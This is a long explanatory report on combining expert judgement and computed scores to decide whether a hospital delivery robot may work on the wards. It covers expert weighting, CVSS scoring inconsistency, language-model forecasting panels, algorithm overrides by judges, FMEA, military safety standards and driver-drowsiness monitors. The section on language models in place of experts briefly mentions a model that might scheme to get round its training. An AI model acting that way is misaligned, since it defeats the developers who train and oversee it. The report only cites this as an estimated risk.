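Averaging experts' best guesses without ranges may be even worse. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that single-number forecasts contain so many extreme errors that adding experts can make the average less accurate. When experts give probability distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels help.

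### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. Only the analyst knows the answers. For the robot, a test question might be how many of last March's requests contained an abbreviated drug name.

Each expert states three values for every question, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the true answer is lower. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers will fall between the outer values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the stated percentages at least this badly by chance. For ten questions, with the answers spread as evenly as possible above and below the middle value, the standard formula gives:

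| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and drops experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose the second and third experts are twice as informative as the first, and nobody is dropped. The first expert then gets 77% of the weight and the second 23%. The third gets less than 1%, despite giving narrow ranges, because most of them were wrong.

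Cooke and colleagues tested the model on 49 studies with 530 experts. They used about 80% of each study's test questions to set performance weights and the rest to compare those weights with equal weights. Performance weights had the better combined score (calibration multiplied by informativeness) in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Average calibration was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), though both are close to 0.5, the average for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

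The differences between experts were too large to be luck. The researchers shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how much panels would vary if no expert were consistently better than the others. The real panel's average calibration ranked in the top 5% of shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

Asking experts about their uncertainty improved the best estimates more than weighting the experts by performance did. The typical error from averaging experts' best guesses was 1.46 times the error from combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Equal weights therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights. The hospital can get most of the improvement with equal weights, which don't require test questions.

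Performance weights face several objections. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison, which performance weights won in 44 of 45 cases, used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. The comparison also measured success with the same score that the method uses to choose weights. The test on 49 studies answers the first criticism but not the second, and Cooke, who invented the method, helped to run it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

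An expert's weight can also depend heavily on which test questions the analyst chooses. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways to leave out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

Related questions cause a further problem. If all ten of the hospital's questions concern the same month, an unforeseen flu outbreak can make a good expert wrong on most of them. Calleo (2026) simulated this effect in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and found that a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent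 ones. Cooke and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of their 530 experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level, but for this reason some of those experts may have been better calibrated than their results suggest.

With six experts and ten questions, the hospital should use equal weights by default. It can also calculate performance weights and, if the two results differ much, find out which expert and which questions cause the difference.

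### Eclipse's rules for experts

Eclipse has written rules for experts who score evidence in its Trustable framework. Experts may assess only statements that could be true or false. They must stay within their own expertise, because an honest outsider will give scores near 0.5, which provide little information about the software. They must also complete calibration exercises, because a specialist without this training is likely to be overconfident.

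The exercises can use statements that a test will later settle. If no test is possible, experts can compare their scores with their own past estimates or with other people's. Before scoring, they should consider whether they relied only on the cited documents, whether the statement needs splitting up, and whether an automatic check would reach a similar conclusion. Eclipse recommends frequent assessments by many people and treats the results as a guide to long-run trends.

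The framework counts unscored evidence as zero, but experts also enter 0 when they are certain that a statement is false. A reader who sees a zero therefore can't tell whether someone has refuted the statement or nobody has looked at it. An expert with no idea either way enters 0.5. If a claim rests on five equally weighted statements and one is unscored, entering 0.5 for that statement raises the claim's score by 0.1. The hospital could prevent this by listing unscored statements separately and requiring a written reason with every score.

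A written reason would also help readers who distrust the numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety arguments, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one a positive view. Some doubted that a single figure could reliably summarise the evidence.

### Checking whether experts agree with themselves

An expert who gives a different answer to the same question months later, without new information, is adding noise. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating the severity of software flaws, shows this problem on a large scale. Security specialists choose among fixed options for eight properties of a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs physical access, and a formula converts their choices into a score from 0 to 10. The same choices always produce the same score, so any inconsistency comes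 from the people choosing.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these 59 people, 68% changed a severity rating, for example from "medium" to "high".

The figure is less dramatic for individual ratings. People changed 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%). They raised 27 and lowered 24, which looks more like noise than a shared change of mind. The researchers had selected two of the four repeated flaws because users disagreed about them in the first survey, so the rate for ordinary flaws may be lower.

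Users also disagreed with one another. One of the eight properties, "scope", records whether a flaw in one component affects others. For each of the five flaws used to test it, about 60% of users chose one option and 40% the other, so two users picked at random would agree about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). One participant said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Another deliberately chose an unsuitable option because it produced the low score that seemed right, so the formula only reproduced a judgement the participant had already made.

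Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people rated. Those who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it. The hospital should therefore write a short guide to marking the planner's plans, with examples of right and wrong ones, and make sure that judges have it in front of them. It can also mix ten plans that each judge has already marked into their next batch, to see whether the verdicts change. A judge who changes three of the ten verdicts needs a clearer guide or a second opinion. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, for example if a judge always approves plans that send insulin to the wrong ward.

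### Language models in place of experts

Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities for their safety argument that other people could reproduce, so they built a Delphi panel out of a language model. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, and assigned them 40 roles such as "Economist – Macroeconomics". The procedure has four steps:

1. Each copy reads a description of a possible event and gives a probability.
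2. A program calculates the average and the spread of the answers.
3. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points or more, every copy receives a summary of the answers and tries again, for up to five rounds.
4. The program calculates a weighted average, giving more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions had already been resolved, but they first appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though those forecasters sometimes had more than six months of extra information. It also gave less extreme probabilities, which may be sensible caution. But the engineer who always says 0.7 shows that good calibration doesn't require much knowledge of individual cases.

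The researchers then applied the panel to eight possible flaws in a safety argument about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round its training. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the results had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This makes the method reproducible, but the 50 "experts" are all one model. If its training data is misleading about how companies behave in an emergency, all 50 may make the same error, and the next ten runs will repeat it. Assigning roles and increasing the randomness of the answers add variety but no independent knowledge.

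A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If n experts each have a typical error of σ, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If 50 experts each have a typical error of 20 points and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 2.8 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 14.3 points, about the same as with two independent experts. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for this panel.

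The weighting rule is also doubtful. It gives the most weight to a copy that ignores all feedback, but people who revised their estimates on the Great Barrier Reef questions usually improved them.

Using different models might help. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. Equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added, and test questions helped to identify those. But no weighting can remove an error that every model makes. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining people and models. The hospital could then use a model to propose reasons that its nurses had overlooked. The nurses should write down their own estimates first, so that the model's figure doesn't influence them.

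### Pressure, blind spots and cost

Experts may have a stake in the answer. Barrett and colleagues cite safety arguments by AI developers as an example of motivated reasoning, because the developers set out to show that their own system is safe. Soares and colleagues note that wishful thinking can distort judgements even without a formal conflict of interest. At the hospital, the supplier's engineer wants the contract, and a nurse may hesitate to criticise a robot that the chief executive has praised in public. Test questions offer little protection, since the engineer can answer them honestly and still skew the estimate that matters. The hospital should ask everyone to declare their interests, and have someone outside the nurses' line of management collect the estimates and keep the record of who gave each one.

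Anonymity doesn't correct for gaps in knowledge that the whole panel shares. Six nurses who have worked only on adult wards may all forget that children climb on things, and averaging their estimates will preserve the mistake. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the organisation whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument. Before the second round, the hospital could ask a nurse from another hospital with a similar robot to write the strongest case against the claim. The hospital should also record why people decline to take part, because a panel made up only of enthusiasts will have blind spots.

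Jiang and colleagues estimate that preparing an expert elicitation takes two weeks to four months and running it takes two to six weeks, and they advise paying the experts. Hemming and colleagues ran their study by email over five weeks. Cooke and colleagues report that most of the effort usually goes into writing clear questions, which a careful decision needs anyway. They also report that the hardest part of performance weighting is finding an analyst who understands the statistics.

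A smaller version would be enough for the children's ward. If eight people each spend half an hour on training and two hours on estimates and discussion, the hospital uses 20 hours of staff time, plus preparation. It can reuse the practice questions for the next ward. For a minor decision, such as moving the robot's charging point, two people could each write down a probability and a reason before they talk.

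## Choosing between a score, a judgement and a mixture

The hospital now has computed scores for some components and expert judgements for others, and it has to turn them into one decision about whether the robot may work on the wards. There are four common ways to use both:

- Experts supply the inputs, and a formula combines them.
- A formula produces a score, and experts take it into account when they decide.
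- The formula's result stands unless an expert overrides it under written rules.
- Scores cover some components and experts cover others, and a bad result for any component blocks release.

### Experts who supply inputs

The research on clinicians and formulas favours letting a formula combine what experts notice, because the formula gives each fact the same weight every time. That consistency alone can improve decisions considerably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a statistical model that learned only from judges' decisions to predict which defendants they would release before trial. Following the model would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did.

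When a mixture fails, it is usually because experts who know the formula choose inputs that produce the answer they want, as one CVSS user admitted doing. The hospital can make this harder by asking different people for different inputs and collecting them all before anyone calculates the result. A formula can also combine honest inputs badly, which is why the car industry moved away from one it had used for decades.

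### Scores that serve as advice

Some American courts give judges a risk score for each defendant but leave the decision to them. The review *Man and machine* reports on the first randomised field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the score's recommendation in 70% of the cases where they had it, but their error rates were not significantly different with the score than without it. The review also cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

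When advice fails, it is usually because it changes very little, which isn't always a loss. An analysis of the trial found that following the score's recommendations would have produced more errors than judges deciding alone, apparently because the score recommended cash bail too readily.

People can also follow advice too readily. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) distinguishes automation bias, in which people comply with a tool too often, from algorithm aversion, in which they ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. It cites evidence that automation bias weakens when people must account for their decisions. *Man and machine* found no sign of over-reliance in the courts, and in Virginia the recommendations' influence declined over time.

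### Overrides under written rules

An override rule makes the formula's result the default and requires a reason for departing from it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied how well bail judges in an American city used their power to override an algorithm. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

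The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. Actual misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than that estimate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

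The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges put more weight on relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug abuse. The weaker judges were swayed by unrelated events. After they heard that another defendant had been arrested for a violent felony while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points. *Man and machine* reports that the weaker judges also tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address predicts little about misconduct. It also notes that the study covered only 62 judges.

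*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes more generally that people are usually wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. The better judges show that this isn't inevitable. But the two groups had similar years of experience, so the hospital couldn't identify its better judges by seniority. It would have to record each person's overrides and how they turned out.

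A European Union regulation quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA) requires banks to document when human judgement may override the models that grade their borrowers, and who approves the override. Banks must also record each override and analyse how the overridden cases perform. Under European guidelines quoted in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should compare the model's accuracy before and after overrides.

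The hospital could run the same comparison on 60 plans that nurses replaced with their own (an invented example):

| Reason the nurse gave | Overrides | Right before override | Right after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact, such as a closed ward | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| "It looked wrong" | 40 | 36 | 26 |
| All | 60 | 38 | 46 |

Overall the nurses corrected more plans than they spoiled, but all of the improvement came from nurses who could name a fact to support their override. Overrides by the other nurses reduced the number of right plans from 36 to 26. The hospital should keep letting nurses override a plan when they can name such a fact, and tell nurses with only a suspicion to ask a colleague to check the plan.

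A hospital can make this comparison more easily than a court, because an experienced nurse can still judge the original plan after someone has replaced it. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) is stricter, and requires banks to recalibrate or replace any model that staff frequently and materially override. This makes sense when staff have information that the model lacks. In the bail study, though, judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, and the algorithm was still more accurate than 90% of the judges. A high override rate is a good reason to investigate, but finding out whether the model or the staff are at fault requires checking the outcomes.

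### Letting any component block release

If computers assess the detector and brakes and experts assess the planner, the hospital doesn't need to combine the results. It sets a requirement for each component and releases the robot only if all of them pass. This design usually fails when somebody averages the results to get a single figure. The original robot's mean of 0.93 would pass a requirement of 0.90, even though its planner got one request in five wrong.

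Separate requirements have two other weaknesses. Every additional check is another chance to block a sound robot by mistake. If five independent checks each fail a sound component 5% of the time, together they block 23% of sound robots. Components that pass separately may also fail when they have to work together, so at least one requirement has to apply to the complete robot on a real errand.

### From a product of ranks to a table

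Car manufacturers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for possible faults in a design. A team of experts rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Traditionally, the team multiplied the three ratings to get a Risk Priority Number between 1 and 1,000, and dealt with the failures with the highest numbers first.

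The ratings below come from examples in Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. The failures themselves are invented:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin goes to the wrong ward | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| The robot's arrival chime is too quiet | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

The team would deal with the chime before an error that could kill a patient. Multiplying the ratings lets poor detection offset trivial severity, even though an undetected nuisance is still only a nuisance. The ratings are also ordinal, so the ranking depends on which numbers are used to label the levels. If the worst severity were labelled 13 instead of 10, the insulin error would score 130 and come first.

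In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that discourages the use of this number, as Dahmke (2021) notes in *Use Action Priority Number instead of Risk Priority Number*. The handbook replaces it with Action Priority, for which the team looks up the three ratings in a table that gives a priority of "high", "medium" or "low". Severity counts most and detection least, so the insulin error comes first and the chime gets a low priority. If the priority is high, the team must improve the design or explain in writing why the current measures are enough. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team need do nothing.

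Careful teams never relied on the product alone. Quality Digest describes an older rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, regardless of its product. The product also remains in use. A standard that SAE International revised in 2021 introduced Action Priority but, according to Barsalou, still lets companies choose either method.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to test whether the table reduces work. Acting on all high and medium priorities required the same number of actions as acting on every product of 100 or more. Acting only on high priorities required fewer. The table's main benefit is therefore that teams work on different failures, although ratings in a real factory may not resemble simulated ones.

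A table also has a drawback. If 40 failures all have high priority, the team can't use it to decide where to start. Barsalou also stresses that Action Priority ranks actions and does not measure risk, so "low" doesn't mean a failure is unlikely.

### Decision trees for software flaws

Many organisations use CVSS severity scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) instead proposed decision trees, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Cert-IST's *SSVC* (2021) explains that CVSS produces a score that someone may use in a decision, while SSVC is a decision process that ends by giving the flaw a status.

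The American cybersecurity agency CISA has its own decision tree for government systems and critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, the tree takes into account whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, how the flaw affects safety, and how widespread the affected product is.

Hospital staff might use a tree to decide how to respond to a flaw in the robot's software, based on whether attackers already exploit it and whether it could injure a patient. They take the robot out of service today if both are true, and wait for the next regular update if neither is. A bank with the same software could use a different tree, because it has no patients to protect. With a single severity score, both organisations would get the same number and have to work out what to do about it.

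There is little evidence that decision trees lead to better decisions. Spring and colleagues presented theirs as a hypothesis and invited others to test it. CISA reports that SSVC has helped it prioritise, but CISA helped create the method. People also have to answer a tree's questions, and they may disagree as much as CVSS users do.

### Software in the American military's safety standard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses numbers for hardware but restricts them for software. An amended version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is still active. For each hazard, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability to look up a risk level in a table. Data on how often the hazard occurs are preferable if they are representative, but engineers may use verbal descriptions such as "remote" if there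 are no data.

For software, the standard states that the probability of failure is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data. This goes further than Littlewood and Strigini, who thought testing could demonstrate modest levels of software reliability. Engineers therefore rate software by its degree of control over the hardware instead of its probability of failure. The categories range from 1, for software that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene, to 5, for software with no effect on safety.

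Severity and control together determine how much work the engineers have to do. If the worst outcome is death and the software is in category 1, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. If they leave any of this unfinished, they have to record the risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for someone with the authority to accept a high risk.

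The planner shows how demanding this is. Insulin delivered to the wrong ward could kill a patient. If a nurse has time to stop a wrong delivery, the planner moves to category 2, but the list of required work stays the same. Only several independent safeguards would put it in category 3 and remove code analysis from the list. An analyst can't read a language model's behaviour in its code, so the hospital probably couldn't finish the work and would have to record a high risk. This prevents anyone from treating a missing number as a good one, though it may seem harsh.

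### Why few assurance specialists use numbers

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports the 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite. The participants had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years, in industries such as cars, aviation and defence. All relied on reviews by colleagues, 12 used defeaters (written reasons why a claim might be false) and nine used checklists. Only two (11%) had used a quantitative confidence method on a real system.

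Many doubted that the methods produce trustworthy results. Some didn't believe that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs. One expected a regulator who saw "86% confidence" to ask for proof. Ten didn't know how to interpret results, for instance whether 0.82 is high enough to put a system into service. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who are used to trusting numbers might trust that one too. Thirteen of the 19 named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence by any method.

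The participants were more positive about defeaters. One participant's company had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it first tried defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that it had missed, and could not easily fix about 12 of them.

The interviews are better evidence of why people avoid quantitative methods than of whether the methods work. Of the 13 participants with a negative opinion, 11 knew about the methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two participants who had used one, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The researchers recruited participants from their own contacts, so the 11% may not hold for the whole profession. Diemert and colleagues describe a stronger objection from Graydon and Holloway, who tried to reproduce the worked examples in publications about such methods and either had little success or got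 implausible results.

### Words with defined meanings

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) addresses these complaints with a small programming language in which experts state their confidence in words. Each word has a deliberately vague meaning, defined by a fuzzy set, which is a set that values can partly belong to. On a scale from 0 to 1, "high" fully covers 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.9. An expert can therefore say "high" without having to justify choosing 0.72 over 0.74.

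Experts also write the rules for deriving confidence in a claim from the claims and evidence below it. In a cruise control example, confidence based only on inspecting the program's code can't exceed "high", however good the inspection. Another rule protects against a weak side branch of the argument. If the side branch is at least "high", the conclusion gets the main branch's level, and otherwise it gets the lower of the two. A rule for the robot might set confidence in it to the lowest level among the detector, brakes and planner. A pharmacist can read that rule and object to it without being able to follow a Bayesian network.

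Certus still has some of the problems of numerical scores. One ready-made rule converts the words into whole numbers and averages them, so that "medium" (3) and "very low" (1) give "low" (2). This rule has the same faults as any other average of grades, although users can write a different one. Two experts may also choose different words for the same evidence. Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that practitioners can use the language or that its results are trustworthy.

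A year later, Diemert and Weber (2026) took up the complaint about extra work in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They estimated how much effort Certus, a Bayesian network and a method based on Dempster-Shafer theory would each require for an argument with about 350 statements, roughly the average size of six published arguments. Dempster-Shafer theory, like subjective logic, keeps doubt separate from disbelief.

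| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Decisions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

In the average case, experts use default settings for four out of five steps. In the worst case, they specify everything by hand, and Certus then requires them to make by far the most decisions because its rules can cover every combination of levels.

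The estimated hours assume 5 minutes to rate a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about combining ratings, timings that Diemert and Weber chose by intuition. The model argument has 132 pieces of evidence, so rating them takes 11 of Certus's 13 hours. The Dempster-Shafer method is estimated to take twice as long, mainly because it requires two ratings of each piece, at 5 minutes per rating. If the second rating took only 1 minute, because the expert had just read the evidence, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 17. Diemert also works for a company that develops assurance-case tools.

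Even 26 hours is only about three working days, which isn't much for a system that could kill someone. If the estimate is roughly right, the lack of evidence that these methods give accurate results is a stronger objection than the extra work.

### What numbers are still good for

A rough number can be useful for comparing options even if nobody should rely on its exact value. For instance, the hospital can take the earlier estimate that 64% of the original robot's errands go well, with 20 obstacles and 20 stops on each, and ask what would happen if the supplier halved one component's failure rate:

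| Change | Errands that go well |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Planner improves from 0.80 to 0.90 | 72% |
| Detector improves from 0.99 to 0.995 | 71% |
| Brakes improve from 0.999 to 0.9995 | 65% |

A detector with a 99% success rate deserves almost as much attention as a planner with 80%, which few people would guess without the calculation. The result depends on the number of obstacles. With five per errand instead of 20, the detector's improvement would add only about 2 points and the planner's about 9. The hospital should therefore count the obstacles in its corridors before it asks the supplier for a better detector.

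There is also a case for requiring numbers, because they let other people check a decision. If an engineer gives each of 50 claims a score of 0.9 and only 30 turn out to be true, a reviewer can see that the engineer was overconfident. An engineer who wrote "high confidence" instead could defend the phrase after almost any outcome. Without a record of scores and outcomes, people may not know how they make their own decisions. *Man and machine* notes that judges claim to weigh many factors when they set bail, but in one experiment a simple rule with two factors best described most participants' decisions.

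The practitioners' fear that managers will trust a baseless number is a good reason not to base the decision on the number alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out of the record. The hospital can require experts to write down a probability and their reasons for it, check it against the outcome, and still base the release on separate requirements for each component. MIL-STD-882E similarly requires engineers to document any numerical definition of probability they use.

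### Authority that grows with performance

The hospital can also choose a partial release. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends matching a system's authority to the trustworthiness it has demonstrated. At first, strict limits keep the consequences of a failure small, and people relax them as their confidence grows. MITRE compares this to the rules for twin-engine aircraft, under which regulators let airlines fly further from emergency landing airports as confidence in the engines' reliability grows.

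MITRE doesn't specify how much evidence each step should require, but the hospital can work it out. As calculated earlier, nurses' checks stop being worthwhile once 95% of plans are right for ordinary deliveries, or 99.5% for drugs whose misdelivery costs ten times as much. To be 95% confident that the plans meet these thresholds, the hospital needs 59 plans without an error for ordinary deliveries and 598 for the drugs. It could therefore stop checking plans for bed linen long before it stops checking those for insulin.

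The hospital must decide beforehand which plans count. If it starts again after every error and waits for 59 correct plans in a row, a planner that is right only 94% of the time will reach that streak after an average of about 625 plans. A busy hospital would soon see such a streak and give the planner authority that its accuracy doesn't justify.

When nurses stop reading plans, they also stop finding some of the errors. Aircraft differ in this respect, because an engine failure is obvious whatever route the aircraft is on. The hospital should therefore keep checking a random sample of plans. It also needs a rule for reducing the system's authority, for instance by restoring every check after a dangerous error or when the supplier replaces the language model.

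### A decision record for the robot

MIL-STD-882E requires a record of each hazard, the assessed risk, the measures taken to reduce it, evidence that they work and formal acceptance of the remaining risk. The hospital can fit the same information for three components on one page. The record below uses the later version of the planner, and its requirements, like the rest of the example, are invented.

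| | Obstacle detector | Brakes | Request planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Robot hits a person | Robot can't stop | Medicine goes to the wrong ward |
| Evidence | 990 of 1,000 test encounters | 3,000 stops, no failure | 846 of 900 day plans right, 54 of 100 night plans |
| Assessed by | Computer | Computer | Ward nurses and pharmacist |
| Requirement | Misses below 2% at walking pace | Failures below 1 in 1,000 | At least 95% right for use without checks |
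| Result | Pass (upper bound 1.7%) | Pass, narrowly | Fail |
| Experts' concerns | No test with mirrored trolleys | None after inspection | Cause of night errors unknown |
| Decision | Release on wards without mirrored trolleys | Release | Day: a nurse checks every plan. Night: blocked |
| Override | Safety officer may stop the robot | Technician may stop the robot | Pharmacist may stop any plan, giving a reason |
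| Forecast to check | About 10 misses in the next 1,000 encounters | At most 1 failure in the next 3,000 stops | About 12 wrong plans in the next 200 by day |
| Reassess after | New trolleys or detector software | New parts, floors or loads | New model, ward or drug list |
| Accepted by | Name and date | Name and date | Name and date |

The record has no overall score. The planner's result limits the whole robot to daytime work, and anyone listed under "Override" may add a restriction but not lift one. If nurses find 30 wrong plans among the first 200 instead of the expected 12 or so, the hospital should withdraw the planner and find out how those requests differ from the ones in the test.

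## Letting a computer evaluate the human operator

The robot depends on the remote operator as well as on the detector, brakes and planner. The hospital could have a computer evaluate the operator in three ways. It could detect that the operator is currently unfit to work, score the operator's skill over several months, or estimate whether the operator or the robot is more likely to do the next task well. Each needs separate evidence, because a skilled operator may be too tired to work tonight, and a fit and skilled one may still be worse than the robot at a particular task.

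Palmer and colleagues left aside machines' trust in people in "The 'Trust V'". The same book, *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016), also contains a proposal by US Navy researchers that autonomous systems should predict when an operator is likely to fail and offer help.

### How monitors detect drowsiness and distraction

Most experience with monitoring an operator's fitness comes from road vehicles. A tired driver makes fewer of the small steering corrections that keep a car straight and more large, sudden ones, so the car wanders in its lane. Software can detect this with sensors that most cars already have. However, *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) notes that crosswinds and bumpy roads also affect steering, and that the method usually works only at higher speeds.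 It is also unsuitable when automation does the steering, as when an operator mostly watches a robot drive itself.

The main alternative is an infrared camera that films the driver's face, even in the dark. Software measures how long the eyes stay closed and where the head and eyes point. Sensors for brain or heart activity could detect drowsiness earlier, but the accurate ones are too intrusive for everyday use.

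Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, defines the states a monitor should recognise in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Deans and colleagues list the detection rates and false-alert limits that it recommends for 2026:

| State | Sign | Share to detect | False alerts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road for 3 to 4 seconds | 80% | 1 in 20 hours |
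| Short distraction | Glances away that add up to 10 seconds in 30 | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | More than 7 on a nine-point sleepiness scale | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for at least 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

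Drowsiness is the hardest state to define because it is partly a feeling. The nine-point scale in the table is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). The monitor has to infer that rating from the driver's face or the car's movements.

A camera can't show whether a person is thinking about the task. Deans and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who supervised automation often reacted late to a threat even though their eyes were on the road and their hands on the wheel. The hospital's operator could also look straight at the screen and not notice that the robot is blocking a fire door.

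### What European type-approval rules require

A manufacturer must get type approval before it can sell a new model of car in the European Union, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the requirements for drowsiness warnings. It has applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, lorries and buses that can exceed 70 km/h. It requires the system to warn drivers by the time they reach level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

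The manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, who normally rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A system's sensitivity is the share of drowsy episodes in which it gives a warning. The average sensitivity must be above 40% in a simulator, or 35% on an open road. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, with a similar reduction for road tests. A legal system can therefore miss more than half of all drowsy episodes. The Commission said it wanted an attainable requirement because the technology was still relatively immature.

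Ten people is also a very small sample. In the smallest permitted simulator test, each person has one drowsy episode, so the system must give at least five correct warnings to exceed 40%. A system that detects only 30% of episodes in the long run would do this about 15% of the time, and one that detects half of them would give fewer than five correct warnings 38% of the time.

The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms. A system that warned every driver every few minutes would meet the sensitivity requirement but violate the duty to minimise errors.

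The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) sets separate rules for distraction warnings. At 50 km/h or more, the system must normally warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it may wait 6 seconds. A United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on these rules in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

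In the official spot check, a test driver looks at up to 14 places, including the lap, the glove box and the touchscreen, at two different speeds. If the system misses a look, the testers repeat it up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses all three. A system that misses a fifth of such looks at random would miss three in a row with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008, so it would pass all 28 checks about 80% of the time (0.992^28). The repeats are meant to filter out test drivers' mistakes, but they also allow a system with a fairly high miss rate to pass.

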